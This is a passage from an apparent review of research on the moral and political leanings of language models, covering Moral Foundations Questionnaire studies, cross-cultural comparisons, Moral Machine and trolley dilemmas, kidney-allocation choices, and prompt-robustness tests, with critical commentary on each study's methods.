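The researchers compared each model with nine groups of people. These came from three samples (1,613 anonymous web users, 7,226 American students and 478 Korean students), each divided into liberals, moderates and conservatives by the participants' own description. The distance between a model and a group is the sum of the differences between their scores, ignoring the sign:

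D = Σ_f |m_f − h_f|

Here m_f is the model's score on foundation f, and h_f is the group's average score. DaVinci2 was 1.23 points from the anonymous conservatives and 4.03 from the anonymous liberals, or about 0.25 and 0.81 points per foundation. The table gives these distances for three of the models, and for DaVinci2 after a prompt that assigned it a political identity.

| Model and prompt | Anonymous liberals | Anonymous moderates | Anonymous conservatives | Closest of the nine groups |
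|---|---|---|---|---|
| DaVinci2, no prompt | 4.03 | 1.48 | 1.23 | Anonymous conservatives (1.23) |
| DaVinci2, "politically liberal" | 2.53 | 1.92 | 2.64 | Korean liberals (1.63) |
| DaVinci2, "politically moderate" | 3.37 | 1.48 | 1.77 | Korean conservatives (1.03) |
| DaVinci2, "politically conservative" | 6.03 | 3.48 | 2.44 | Anonymous conservatives (2.44) |
| DaVinci3, no prompt | 4.03 | 3.42 | 2.77 | Korean moderates (1.82) |
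| PaLM, no prompt | 3.88 | 2.75 | 2.77 | Korean conservatives (0.90) |

Babbage and Curie also came closest to conservative groups. Abdulhai and colleagues concluded that most of the models answered most like conservatives, and suggested that the training data might lean slightly that way. The figures support a weaker claim, because some of the gaps between groups were small. DaVinci2 was clearly far from the liberals, but it was only 0.25 points closer to the anonymous conservatives than to the moderates, summed over five foundations. PaLM was only 0.03 points closer to its nearest group than to the next, and DaVinci3 only 0.02.

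The result may reflect a tendency to agree with statements rather than a political leaning. The MFQ has no reverse-scored items, so agreement always raises a score, and a model that tends to agree with whatever it reads will score high on every foundation. That puts it close to conservatives, who usually rate all five foundations about equally, while liberals usually rate care and fairness well above the rest. Delphi had agreed with every statement. Abdulhai and colleagues did not test whether DaVinci2 also tended to agree, but its scores were fairly even across the foundations. They suggested a different explanation, that GPT-3's training data may have contained completed copies of the MFQ, mostly from conservatives.

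To test whether the scores depended on context, the researchers put 50 different random pieces of dialogue from books before the questionnaire, one at a time. DaVinci2's scores for fairness and loyalty hardly changed, but its scores for care and authority varied more. PaLM's scores were steadier than DaVinci2's. The researchers took these results as evidence of a consistent moral tendency, but they tested only the effect of irrelevant context, since the dialogues had nothing to do with morality.

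A single sentence about politics had a much larger effect. Telling DaVinci2 it was politically liberal brought it 1.5 points closer to the anonymous liberals. Telling it that it was conservative doubled its distance from the anonymous conservatives, partly because it then gave little weight to fairness, which real conservatives value. Abdulhai and colleagues suggest the model learned a caricature of conservatism from its training data. The other models did not adapt to the political prompts in the same way.

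DaVinci3 also gave the same answer in every run on five of the first ten items, whereas DaVinci2's answers varied on all ten. Park and colleagues likewise reported near-uniform answers from GPT-3.5, the model family that includes DaVinci3. Repeated runs of such a model can't stand in for a sample of people, because people disagree with one another.

### The donation experiment

Abdulhai and colleagues also wanted to know whether MFQ scores were related to a model's behaviour on another task. They tried a range of one-sentence prompts on DaVinci2 and, for each foundation, kept the one that most raised its score relative to the others. The scores did not move independently. The researchers could not find a prompt that raised fairness without also raising care, and a sentence they had tried for authority, about some people being more important than others, worked best for purity.

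With one of these prompts in place, the model then talked with a charity worker who asked for a donation to Save the Children. If it agreed, it could choose an amount between $10 and $250. The researchers repeated this with no prompt and with the three political prompts.

| Prompt | Average donation | Reported spread |
|---|---|---|
| None | $93 | 15 |
| Care: "You do not like to cause harm." | $88 | 35 |
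| Fairness: "You believe the rich and poor should be treated with equity." | $108 | 17 |
| Loyalty: "You would sacrifice yourself for your country." | $145 | 6 |
| Authority: "You believe in traditional roles." | $98 | 36 |
| Purity: "You believe that some people are more important than others." | $112 | 15 |
| "You are politically liberal." | $96 | 8 |
| "You are politically moderate." | $79 | 10 |
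| "You are politically conservative." | $24 | 51 |

The average under the conservative prompt is low because the model refused to give anything in seven of ten runs. The researchers inferred that MFQ scores are linked to behaviour on other tasks, so a consistent bias in the scores may indicate a consistent bias elsewhere.

Abdulhai and colleagues tested whether a prompt that changes a model's answers to the Moral Foundations Questionnaire (MFQ) also changes its donations, which is a different question from whether its default score predicts what it does. Without a prompt, DaVinci2's MFQ scores were closest to those of conservatives, yet it gave $93, almost the same as under the liberal prompt. The conservative prompt cut donations by three quarters. The loyalty and authority prompts did not reduce them, although they raised the model's scores on two foundations that conservatives value more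 than liberals do. Abdulhai and colleagues acknowledge that these results are somewhat contradictory.

A prompt about sacrificing oneself for one's country could also encourage generosity directly, whatever its effect on the loyalty score. An experiment on one model cannot show whether default scores predict donations. Researchers would have to measure many models without such prompts and check whether those with higher loyalty scores give more.

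### From conservative to liberal

Other researchers were meanwhile reporting that ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, leaned left. Jochen Hartmann, Jasper Schwenzow and Maximilian Witte described its orientation as left-libertarian in the title of a paper from January 2023. Researchers who gave the Political Compass Test to commercial models often placed them in the same quadrant, according to *Moral Lenses, Political Coordinates* (2026). (Paul Röttger and colleagues later retested models on it under other wordings and formats.)

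The results differ partly because of the questionnaires used. The Political Compass Test asks for political opinions directly, whereas Abdulhai and colleagues looked for the group of people whose average MFQ scores were closest to the model's. A model that rates all five foundations about equally can resemble conservatives on the MFQ and still choose left-wing answers on the Political Compass Test.

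Training is the other likely cause. OpenAI is thought to have trained DaVinci3 with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards a model for responses that people prefer. Abdulhai and colleagues suggest that this training may have corrected a conservative bias in the data. They also say it seems to have moved the model further from human answers in general, and cite work by Ethan Perez and colleagues (2022) in which such training made a model's political views more extreme.

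The reported distances don't clearly support either suggestion. DaVinci3 was closer than DaVinci2 to five of the nine human groups, including all three Korean ones, further from three, and exactly as far from the anonymous liberals. Within the anonymous sample, DaVinci3 was still closest to the conservatives.

*Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (Kirgis, 2025) made a fairer comparison by giving the same test to 21 models of different ages from six companies, ranging from GPT-3.5-Turbo to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3. Each model rated the wrongness of 116 of the Moral Foundations Vignettes from 0 to 4, and Kirgis compared the ratings with those of a nationally representative American sample.

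On average, the models rated violations of care, fairness and liberty as more serious than people did, and violations of loyalty, authority and purity as less serious. The gap was widest for loyalty, especially in OpenAI's models. For almost every company, the larger and more capable models were further from the human ratings than the smaller and earlier ones. Most models also gave a rating of about zero to mere breaches of social convention, like the ketchup case that Delphi condemned.

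Models probably shifted towards the foundations that American liberals emphasise, at least between the generations that Kirgis tested. It is much less certain that the models of 2022 were conservative. Kirgis could not identify the cause of the shift. Models from the same company gave similar ratings, which would fit an effect of fine-tuning, but he did not compare any model before and after fine-tuning. He suggests that loyalty vignettes often set loyalty against honesty, which companies deliberately train into their models. For instance, an employee who jokes with competitors about his firm's bad year is disloyal but truthful.

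Kirgis also checked whether the foundations correlate in models as they do in people. Models that rated loyalty violations severely tended to do the same for authority and purity, as the theory predicts. Care and fairness, which should also correlate, did not do so strongly, but care correlated strongly with authority and purity. He attributes this to companies' efforts to prevent toxic output of any kind. If he is right, a high care score may partly reflect caution about offensive content, and would not mean quite the same in a model as in a person. He also notes that Nunes and colleagues found significant inconsistencies between models' answers to the MFQ and to the vignettes.

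### The same questionnaire in other languages

The comparisons above all used English prompts, but Aksoy gave the MFQ-2 to GPT-3.5-Turbo, GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 8B and MistralNeMo in eight languages, with 100 runs per model in each language. Aksoy required the models to choose an answer and forbade them to explain, apologise or use words such as "cannot" and "however". Aksoy then compared the answers in four languages classed as Western (English, French, Spanish and Russian) with those in four classed as non-Western (Arabic, Farsi, Japanese and Chinese).

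All four models scored higher on care, loyalty and purity in the Western languages than in the others. GPT-3.5-Turbo, for example, averaged 4.70 on care in the Western languages and 4.07 in the others, on a scale from 1 to 5. Aksoy concluded that the models adapt to each language rather than impose English norms on all of them, though they may carry cultural biases.

The differences between languages are real, but adaptation to culture is a doubtful explanation. Chinese respondents to the MFQ-2 rated loyalty highly, whereas the models Aksoy tested gave loyalty lower ratings in the non-Western languages as a group. Haslett and colleagues prefer the simpler explanation that models do worse at moral reasoning, as at other tasks, in languages with less training text. The very small p-values don't help to decide between the two explanations, because with 100 runs of the same model in each language,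 even a minor effect of translation would be statistically significant.

Aksoy's figures also don't fit neatly with calling the models liberal. Equality had the lowest average of the six foundations for every model in both groups of languages. Its averages ranged from 2.2 to 3.1, compared with 2.8 to 4.2 for proportionality. Most of the equality items are about everyone having the same income or resources. The original MFQ has a single fairness score, so a model can score high on fairness there without favouring economic equality.

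In 2024, Aditi Khandelwal and colleagues built a multilingual version of the Defining Issues Test to find out whether models' moral reasoning changes with the language of the prompt. Haslett and colleagues count this work among the evidence that larger and newer models respond to dilemmas more consistently across languages. They add that this consistency may only mean that a Western bias appears in every language.

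### National personas

A persona prompt tells a model to answer as a described person. Münker (2025), in *Cultural Bias in Large Language Models*, gave six open models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families a persona from each of 19 countries, had each combination answer the MFQ-2 50 times, and compared the results with human data. He concluded that the models flatten moral differences between cultures, represent Western countries better than others, and mostly give answers that are statistically indistinguishable from one persona to the next. (His text lists liberty among the six foundations of the MFQ-2, which is an error; his results use the correct names.)

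His published results contradict two of these conclusions. The models' average distance from human answers was 1.57 for the five European countries and 1.42 for the five African ones. The models fit South Africa best of all 19 countries, and they fit New Zealand and Ireland worse than Egypt and Kenya. Japan was the clear outlier at 2.97. Some of the individual distances cannot be average differences per item, which is how he describes them, because they exceed 4, the largest difference possible on a scale from 1 to 5. Comparisons between countries may still hold if he computed all the distances in the same way.

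The personas did change most models' answers, though not necessarily to resemble those of the people they named. The country in the prompt made a statistically significant difference on 34 of the 36 items for Qwen 2.5 7B, 33 for Qwen 2.5 72B and 32 for Mistral 123B. Only Mistral 7B, with significant differences on two items, fits Münker's description of personas as mostly without effect. The claim about flattening has better support, at least for Llama 3.1 8B, whose answers varied less between countries than people's did.

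### Chinese and American models

Nearly all the evidence of a Western slant came from models made by Western companies. Xuelin Liu and colleagues (2024) found that two American models expressed individualist values and two Chinese models expressed collectivist values. This suggested that a model's origin matters, but their human sample was 30 Chinese university students. In 2025, Haslett and colleagues ran a much larger test, giving the MFQ-2 and the ethics items of the World Values Survey to ten American and ten Chinese models, including Claude Opus 4, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2.

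The researchers gave each questionnaire 20 times in each of six conditions, which combined two languages (English or Chinese) with three persona settings (American, Chinese or none). Some respondents use high ratings throughout, so the researchers rescaled every set of ratings to a mean of zero and the same spread. They then compared each model's pattern of ratings with each person's using cosine similarity, which after this rescaling is the same as an ordinary correlation.

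All 20 models answered more like Americans than like Chinese people. On the MFQ-2, the average difference in similarity was about .175, with no evidence that it was smaller for Chinese models. On the World Values Survey, Chinese models leaned slightly less towards American answers, but this effect was a tenth the size of the overall difference. Writing the prompt in a respondent's own language made a model's MFQ-2 answers only .017 more similar to theirs, and including their nationality made the answers only .014 more similar.

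Leaving out the care items reduced the difference on the MFQ-2 by about a third. Americans and models gave these items their highest ratings, while Chinese respondents gave them average ones. On the World Values Survey, the models, like Americans, rated homosexuality and casual sex as more justifiable than Chinese respondents did, and corporal punishment as less justifiable.

Haslett and colleagues offer three explanations: about half the text on the web is in English, Chinese companies may have trained their models on the output of American ones, and developers everywhere train models to be harmless. The third fits the MFQ-2 result well, since the care items are about avoiding harm. The researchers could not test any of these explanations because companies do not publish their training data.

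The result has two limits. First, five models, including GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4, refused in all 20 runs to answer some World Values Survey items, such as whether abortion is justifiable, and the researchers left them out of the main analysis of that survey. Second, even the average Chinese answers to the MFQ-2 lean slightly towards Americans, although the researchers found a substantially greater lean in all 20 models.

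### Estimating other people's values

In March 2026 Aliah Zewail, Alexandra Figueroa, Jesse Graham and Mohammad Atari published *Moral Stereotyping in Large Language Models* in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. They asked models to estimate how the average person in each of 48 countries would answer the MFQ-2, rather than to give their own answers. The correct answers came from a survey of 90,802 people, weighted to match each country's population by age and sex.

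Dolan (2026) reports in *Scientists tested AI's moral compass* that researchers asked several versions of GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o every questionnaire item ten times for each country, and ran similar tests on Llama and Gemini models. The models overestimated the moral concerns of people in Western countries such as the United States and Australia, and underestimated those of people in countries such as Nigeria, Morocco and Indonesia. The errors were largest for the Middle East and sub-Saharan Africa. For most countries, the models underestimated concern for equality and purity.

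The pattern held when the researchers surveyed another 4,666 people in nine countries and prompted the models in the local languages. It also appeared with a questionnaire based on a different theory, which treats morality as a set of strategies for cooperation. Part of the pattern could arise because the models' estimates vary too little between countries, which would make them too low where people's real ratings are high and too high where they are low. Zewail, the lead author, concludes in UMass Amherst's *Aliah Zewail Leads New Research on Moral Stereotyping in Large Language Models* that social scientists should not replace human participants with language models.

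The study measures something different from the research on models' own answers, although both use the MFQ-2 and both find a Western slant. A model could estimate Moroccan answers perfectly and still give American ones when asked for its own, or the reverse. Persona prompts mix the two tasks. If a model answers "as" a Moroccan and doesn't match real Moroccans, its estimate of their views may be wrong, or the persona may have only partly displaced its default answers.

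## What did trolley-style dilemmas report about models?

A dilemma forces a model to choose between values that it could rate equally highly on a questionnaire. Most dilemma research on language models adapts the Moral Machine, because a program can generate thousands of its cases and millions of human answers already exist. On the starkest questions, such as whether to save more lives or fewer, models usually took the same side as most people, but did so more uniformly than people did. The reasons they gave did not fit well under either of the usual labels, utilitarian and deontological.

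### How choices become a number

The two groups in a Moral Machine dilemma may differ in several ways at once, so a single choice does not show which difference mattered. But the attributes vary at random, within some constraints. Over thousands of dilemmas, the young and elderly groups are therefore alike on average in everything except age, so if the respondent spares the young more often, age is the reason.

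Researchers call the size of this effect the average marginal component effect, or AMCE. For two levels of an attribute, a and b, it is

AMCE = the average over x of [P(spares a | x) − P(spares b | x)]

Here x stands for a combination of all the other attributes. When a group with a always faces a group with b, the AMCE ranges from 1 (the respondent always spares a) to −1 (the respondent always spares b), and 0 means no overall preference.

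Suppose a model faces 1,000 dilemmas between a young pedestrian and an elderly one. In half of them only the young pedestrian is crossing legally, and in the other half only the elderly one is.

| Who is crossing legally | Dilemmas | Model spares the young | Model spares the elderly | Difference in probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The young pedestrian | 500 | 450 | 50 | 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 |
| The elderly pedestrian | 500 | 250 | 250 | 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 |
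| Both halves together | 1,000 | 700 | 300 | 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 |

The AMCE for age is 0.4. The model also spares the lawful pedestrian in 700 dilemmas (450 + 250), so its AMCE for legality is 0.4 too. Neither number shows that the model favours the young only when they obey the law. A second model that spared the young pedestrian 70% of the time, regardless of who was crossing legally, would have the same AMCE for age.

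The AMCE also means something different for a crowd than for an individual. If 70% of people always spare the young and 30% always spare the elderly, the crowd's AMCE is 0.4, but each person's is 1 or −1. A model that always follows one rule will look extreme next to that crowd, even if most people in it follow the same rule.

### The Moral Machine on four models, then 75

Takemoto (2023), in *The Moral Machine Experiment on Large Language Models*, gave written versions of the dilemmas to GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Google's PaLM 2 and a small version of Meta's Llama 2. Each model got 50,000 dilemmas, except GPT-4, which got 10,000 because of the cost. Takemoto asked the models which case was "better for autonomous driving", which is a question about policy rather than about what the model itself would do.

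Takemoto discarded answers that chose neither case. They made up about 5% of the answers from both OpenAI models, 20% from Llama 2 and almost none from PaLM 2. A larger Llama 2 model, with 13 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), gave almost no valid answers, and Takemoto left it out.

| Model | Three strongest preferences | A difference from people |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | More lives, humans over pets, females over males | Stronger preference for females |
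| GPT-4 | Humans over pets, more lives, the law-abiding | All three preferences stronger |
| PaLM 2 | Pedestrians over passengers, humans over pets, females over males | Slight preference for saving fewer lives |
| Llama 2 | More lives, higher social status, passengers over pedestrians | Nearly neutral between humans and pets |

Takemoto compared each model with people overall using the Euclidean distance between their AMCEs on nine attributes, which is the square root of the sum of the squared differences. The two OpenAI models were closest to people, and PaLM 2 was furthest away.

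PaLM 2's slight preference for saving smaller groups was probably a reading error. When Takemoto asked the model why it had saved the smaller group, it often answered that this would result in fewer deaths. It gave the same explanation when the two groups were equal in size. The AMCE measures how an attribute affects the choice, but it doesn't distinguish an effect caused by a moral principle from one caused by misreading the scenario.

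The models had strong preferences on some attributes where people in the Moral Machine data had only mild ones. Takemoto suggests that this is because training rewards models for confident predictions, and that Western training text may have exaggerated Western preferences. Both are possible, but some of the difference would appear anyway, because the human figures are averages over millions of people who disagreed with each other.

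Muhammad Shahrul Zaim bin Ahmad and Takemoto later extended the survey to 52 models and found that larger ones agreed better with people. Takemoto (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, tested the relationship again on 75 configurations, from 0.27 billion to a trillion parameters. Some configurations were the same model with its extended reasoning switched on or off. For distance D and size S, the best-fitting curve was

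D ∝ S^(−0.10)

A model ten times larger is therefore about 21% closer to people, since 10^(−0.10) is 0.79. Halving the distance would take a model about a thousand times larger. Size accounted for half of the variation between models. Companies do not publish the sizes of their proprietary models, so those figures were outside estimates.

Models that wrote out extended reasoning before answering were also closer to people, mainly when the models were small. The fitted coefficients imply a distance about 30% shorter at one billion parameters and 9% shorter at 100 billion. Release date made no difference once Takemoto had accounted for size, but 95% of the models came from 2024 and 2025, so a trend over time would have been hard to detect.

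Takemoto describes this as a scaling law for moral judgment. Better comprehension could explain much of it. A model too small to keep track of who is in the car will choose more or less at random, so its AMCEs will be near zero and at some distance from people's. As models get better at following the scenario, their choices will start to favor humans over pets and more lives over fewer, the preferences people hold most strongly. This would also explain why reasoning helps small models most.

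The trend does not carry over to other instruments either. Kirgis found the reverse for almost every company on the Moral Foundations Vignettes.

### Trolley problems in 107 languages

In *Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems*, Jin, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model's preferences depend on the language of the dilemma. They wrote 460 short cases in English, covering six dimensions (species, sex, fitness, social status, age and number of lives), and used Google Translate to translate them into 107 languages. They presented the two options in both orders, for a total of 98,440 prompts, and gave these to 19 models at a temperature of zero.

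For each dimension, the researchers calculated how often a model chose a given side, such as the young over the elderly. This share, p, carries the same information as an AMCE in a simple two-way choice, where the AMCE is 2p − 1. Their misalignment score is the Euclidean distance between the model's six shares and the human ones:

MIS = √[Σ_i (p_i,human − p_i,model)²]

It can range from 0 to √6 (about 2.45). The researchers matched languages to countries to get the human figures. They weighted each language by its number of speakers to get one score per model.

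Only Llama 3.1 70B, Llama 3 70B and the much smaller Llama 3 8B scored below 0.6. GPT-4o Mini made choices furthest from people's. It nearly always took the same side on each dimension, and it spared humans over animals in every case. Across the 19 models, sex was the dimension most closely correlated with the overall score (0.87), because the worst-scoring models strongly favoured women.

The score penalises consistency. Suppose that 75% of people choose the same side on each of the six dimensions. A model that always agrees with this majority is off by 0.25 on every dimension and scores 0.25 × √6, or 0.61. A model that ignores the content and always picks the first option has a share of 0.5 on every dimension, because each dilemma appears in both orders. It is also off by 0.25 on each and scores 0.61. If the human majority were any smaller, the model that ignores the content would score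 better.

At a temperature of zero, a moderate share in these data, such as a 70–30 split, comes from different answers to different cases, and either a morally relevant detail or a trivial one could cause the difference. Jin and colleagues reworded the prompts in five ways for Llama 3 8B and 70B, two of their three best-scoring models, in 14 languages. At least four of the five versions gave the same answer 75.9% of the time. Coin flips would agree this often 37.5% of the time, so most answers stayed the same, but a fair number depended on the phrasing.

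All 19 models answered differently in different languages. For Llama 3.1 70B, the researchers grouped the languages into four clusters by the model's preferences. In the cluster that included Georgian, Filipino and Maltese, the model gave more weight to animals' lives, whereas in the other three it always favoured humans. In another cluster, which included Hungarian and Kazakh, it was close to neutral between fit and unfit people. The clusters match no obvious cultural region, so translation may explain them as well as culture does.

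The researchers expected worse scores in less widely spoken languages, but most models showed no such pattern. Llama 3.1 70B scored 0.58 in English, 0.38 in Chinese and 0.37 in Luxembourgish.

Refusals complicate the comparison with people's answers. GPT-3 refused 12.1% of the dilemmas, and newer models refused more, especially when choosing between a man and a woman. To reduce refusals, Jin and colleagues ended the prompt partway through a sentence, so the model only had to name whom the car should save. They also altered four open models internally to suppress refusals, which brought their answers closer to people's. Some of the reported misalignment may therefore come from safety training that discourages such answers rather than from unusual preferences about whom to save.

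### Reasons before and after the choice

Choosing to save five people rather than one is compatible with several moral theories, so *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?* (Samway, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2025) studied the reasons models gave. Consequentialist theories, which include utilitarianism, judge actions by their outcomes. The researchers wrote 640 dilemmas about self-driving cars and used two kinds of prompt, one telling the model to think step by step and then decide, and the other telling it to decide and then explain.

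After reading about 100 responses, the researchers listed 16 reasons, eight consequentialist and eight deontological. The consequentialist reasons included saving the most lives and maximising future contributions to society, and the deontological ones included equality, obedience to the law and protection of the vulnerable. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, then labelled every response. On a sample that the researchers labelled by hand, it scored 0.82 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement.

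One measure is the share of consequentialist reasons minus the share of deontological ones. The other, called utility, applies to dilemmas with groups of unequal size. It runs from 0, when the model always saves the smaller group, to 1, when it always saves the larger.

| Prompt | Consequentialist minus deontological | Implied share of consequentialist reasons | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reason, then decide | 0.05 | 53% | 0.79 |
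| Decide, then explain | 0.23 | 62% | 0.64 |

When models reasoned before choosing, they referred to outcomes less but saved the larger group more often. Samway and colleagues suggest that a model forced to choose immediately relies on associations with types of people learned in training, then justifies the choice by its outcomes. Their data fit this account, because the reasons models gave before choosing were more strongly related to their choices than the explanations they gave afterwards. The researchers acknowledge that even the earlier reasoning may not reveal what produced the choice.

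They also describe the reasoning before a choice as mostly deontological, but by their own averages slightly more than half of the reasons were consequentialist. This was mainly because of dilemmas about age, where the difference was 0.36, compared with −0.14 in dilemmas about sex. The averages do support the claim that explanations after a choice lean further towards consequences.

The type of dilemma had a large effect on the reasons every model gave. Models gave more deontological reasons when the two groups were equal in size and more consequentialist ones when they were not, and this difference was larger in more capable models. Some of the difference is inevitable given the design, because saving more lives can't be a reason to choose between groups of the same size.

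The labels are also imprecise. Models that appealed more often to equality, which the researchers count as deontological, saved the larger group more often. This makes sense if every life counts equally, because saving the larger group then saves more of what matters. Thomson's 1985 argument for turning the trolley, which also saves more people, rested on rights. The number of lives saved therefore doesn't show which moral theory is behind a choice, and the number of reasons of each type depends on how the researchers classified them.

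A utilitarian label may also fail to hold between models of the same family. Samway and colleagues paired six reasoning models, which developers train to deliberate before answering, with similar ordinary models. All six saved the larger group more often than their partners, and five gave more consequentialist reasons. The largest difference in utility was between Llama 3.1 8B, at 0.58, and a reasoning version of it, at 0.87. (Pfeffer, Krügel and Uhl had reported a similar difference between OpenAI's o1-mini and GPT-4o, though a replication found that such results depend partly on the wording.)

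In *Human Realignment*, Engel, Hermstrüwer and Kim (2025) tested whether instructions could change the models' verdicts. They treated OpenAI's models as possible aids to legal decisions and gave them the trolley problem and similar dilemmas. Without special instructions, the models differed markedly from human subjects in their decisions. The researchers then told the models which normative approach to follow.

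GPT-3.5 responded to the instructions but often refused to decide. GPT-4 was thoroughly utilitarian and essentially ignored an instruction to decide on deontological grounds. The newer o3-mini followed that instruction faithfully, but did not balance the two approaches when told to. The label "utilitarian" therefore fit GPT-4 almost regardless of instructions, whereas calling o3-mini utilitarian or deontological would describe only what it did under a particular prompt.

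Models appear less utilitarian in some other dilemmas. Garcia, Qian and Palminteri (2024), in *The Moral Turing Test*, found that models, like people, tended to reject morally complex utilitarian choices, and that models were more sensitive than people to personal framing. This is compatible with a high utility score on car dilemmas. A model can choose to save the larger of two groups of pedestrians and still refuse to push the man off the footbridge, because pushing him means harming one person as a means of saving others.

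### Who gets the kidney?

Self-driving-car dilemmas are remote from most moral decisions, but hospitals do have to decide who gets a scarce organ. In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2025) gave models simplified versions of this choice. The team presented the work at a conference on fairness and accountability in June 2026, according to Fetzer's Penn State article *Who gets the kidney?* (2026). The models are older than that date suggests, and include GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1.

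Each question described two patients and one available kidney. In the first experiment, the patients differed in age, alcohol consumption and number of dependents. The researchers took 14 such pairs from an earlier study of people and ran each model through the set 60 times at a temperature of 1. They kept the model's earlier answers in the conversation, just as a person would remember their own.

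When only age or only drinking differed, the models mostly chose the younger patient or the lighter drinker, as most people did. They diverged on dependents, where Claude 3.5 Haiku preferred the patient with fewer. Dickerson and colleagues suggest that people consider how a death would affect the patient's family, while some models give this little weight.

The models' answers also varied much less than people's. On average, 17.3% of people chose the less popular patient in a pair. The equivalent figure for repeated runs of a model ranged from 0.24% (two answers out of 840) for Llama 3.3 70B to 6.2% for Claude 3.5 Haiku.

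The researchers anticipate the objection that one model sampled many times is not a population, and reply that users may consult the same model repeatedly, so its full range of answers matters in practice. That is a fair point about the effects of using such a system, since a single rule applied in every hospital would leave no room for the minority view. But it doesn't follow that the model should vary its answers. Two patients in identical circumstances have a claim to the same treatment, and the human figure reflects disagreement between people, not individuals choosing at random.

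A second experiment examined how respondents combine considerations. It compared eight invented patients, each young or old, a rare or frequent drinker, and either otherwise healthy or in remission from skin cancer. There are 28 possible pairs, and 289 people had judged all of them. People generally put age before drinking, but could favour an older patient over a younger one who drank frequently and had had cancer.

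Some models allowed no such exceptions. Both DeepSeek models always chose the younger patient, whatever the other facts. Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 2.0 Flash always chose the patient who rarely drank. Philosophers call this a lexical ordering, because dictionaries sort words by first letter before second. This difference from people is more informative than the lack of variation, because a model that agrees with people about each attribute alone can still choose a different patient when the attributes conflict.

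In a third experiment, when one patient was better placed on every attribute, over 90% of people agreed on the choice and models matched them almost perfectly. In the pairs that had divided people, most models often favoured the patient whom a minority of people had chosen. The models gave more weight to expected years of life gained, while people gave more weight to time on the waiting list.

The researchers then added a third option, to flip a coin. People used it across nearly all the pairs, but models hardly ever did. Claude 3.5 Haiku used it more than any other model, but still much less than people. The researchers also tried other ways of declining to choose, including "Both patients deserve the kidney" and "I need more information", and the models rarely chose those either. This comparison is fairer than the one about variation because each person had the same option as the model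 in the same question.

It is less clear why people flip the coin. Hadi Hosseini, who led the study, told Fetzer that people may not want to accept agency over the outcome. If so, people might flip the coin to avoid responsibility or because they recognize that two claims are equally strong, so a model that declines to flip it is not necessarily overconfident.

Training changed the models' choices, but they still often failed to predict when a person would flip a coin instead of choosing. Dickerson and colleagues trained four open models on 30 decisions from each of 132 people, then tested them on ten more from each. The best, Qwen-3-14B, went from predicting 58% of choices correctly to 77%, about the same as a simple decision tree trained only on those data. When coin flips were included, its accuracy rose from 45% to 66%. The models did flip coins after training, but more than 60% of their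 flips were in cases where the person had made a choice, and they missed more than three quarters of the cases where the person had flipped.

### Matching the average person

Nearly all of this research measures how far models' answers are from human answers. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar criticise this focus because it may miss the reasoning that models need in actual use. Human answers are also a less reliable standard than a single distance suggests.

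The human averages used for comparison depend on who answered and how. Takemoto notes that the Moral Machine data come predominantly from Western countries, and that the distances between models and people might change if researchers compared models with a particular culture instead. Takemoto had also pointed out in 2023 that many people chose a neutral option when similar dilemmas offered one. A forced choice turns their indifference into an apparent preference, so a model's match with the resulting average partly reflects the answer format.

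Even an accurately measured average may not match anyone's moral view. If 70% of people would spare one group and 30% the other, both sides may have carefully considered reasons, but a model that splits its answers 70–30 follows neither side's reasoning. It may have learned how common each answer is, or its choices may depend on details that both sides would consider irrelevant.

A model's agreement with most people is not evidence that its choices are right. People in the Moral Machine data favoured women slightly over men and people of high status over those of low status. A model that ignored sex and status would be further from the human average but closer to the principle of equal treatment, which Takemoto traces to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and to Germany's ethics commission on automated driving. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that their human data describe how people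 respond, not how a system should act.

The same caution applies to disagreement. *Pull or Not to Pull?* (Ding, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) compared the choices of 14 models with the votes of visitors to an online trolley game. Several dilemmas make no sense as printed in the paper, so its overall rates of agreement mean little, but two of the clear ones are useful. In the ordinary switch case, 73% of people pulled the lever, and so did every model. When the lever would kill the person pulling it, only 38% of people pulled it, but every model still did. The second result would count as misalignment on a distance score, although many people would admire the choice. A model also sacrifices nothing by making that choice, since it has no life to give up.

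A close match supports the prediction that, on dilemmas of the same kind and format, the model will tend to favour what most of those respondents favoured. A large mismatch gives researchers a reason to examine individual answers, which is how Takemoto found that PaLM 2 was miscounting the deaths.

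## Do the answers survive a change of wording, order or format?

A person with a settled view on a dilemma should give the same verdict when someone rephrases the question or reorders the answer options. Researchers test models for this with prompt variants, which are reworded, reordered or reformatted versions of an item that keep its moral content. A changed answer is called a flip, and the flip rate is the share of answers that flip. Models often keep their broad leanings in these tests, even though many of their individual answers change.

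A flip rate needs a baseline, because a model that samples its answers can change them even when the prompt stays the same. If it chooses an action with probability 0.9, two runs of one prompt will disagree 18% of the time (2 × 0.9 × 0.1). Setting the temperature to zero removes this variation but exaggerates small shifts, because a drop in an option's probability from 51% to 49% then counts as a complete reversal.

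### The order and labels of the options

Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, retested Takemoto's results on the Moral Machine. They repeated the experiment on Llama2-7b-Chat and got virtually the same preferences. When they changed the option labels from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)", the model almost always chose (B) or gave no valid answer, and nearly all of its apparent preferences reversed.

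A model that always chooses (B) should show no preferences if each kind of person appears equally often in both positions. Oh and Demberg found that Takemoto's program had not balanced the positions. In the dilemmas about the number of lives, choosing the first case saved the larger group 6,256 times and the smaller group 2,086 times. A model that always chose the first case would save the larger group 75% of the time, giving an average marginal component effect (AMCE) of 0.5, and one that always chose the second would have an AMCE of −0.5.

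This flaw explains the reversal under the new labels better than it explains the original result. With the original labels, Llama2-7b-Chat chose Case 1 in 53% of its valid answers. If those choices had not depended on the content, the imbalance would have produced an AMCE of only about 0.03.

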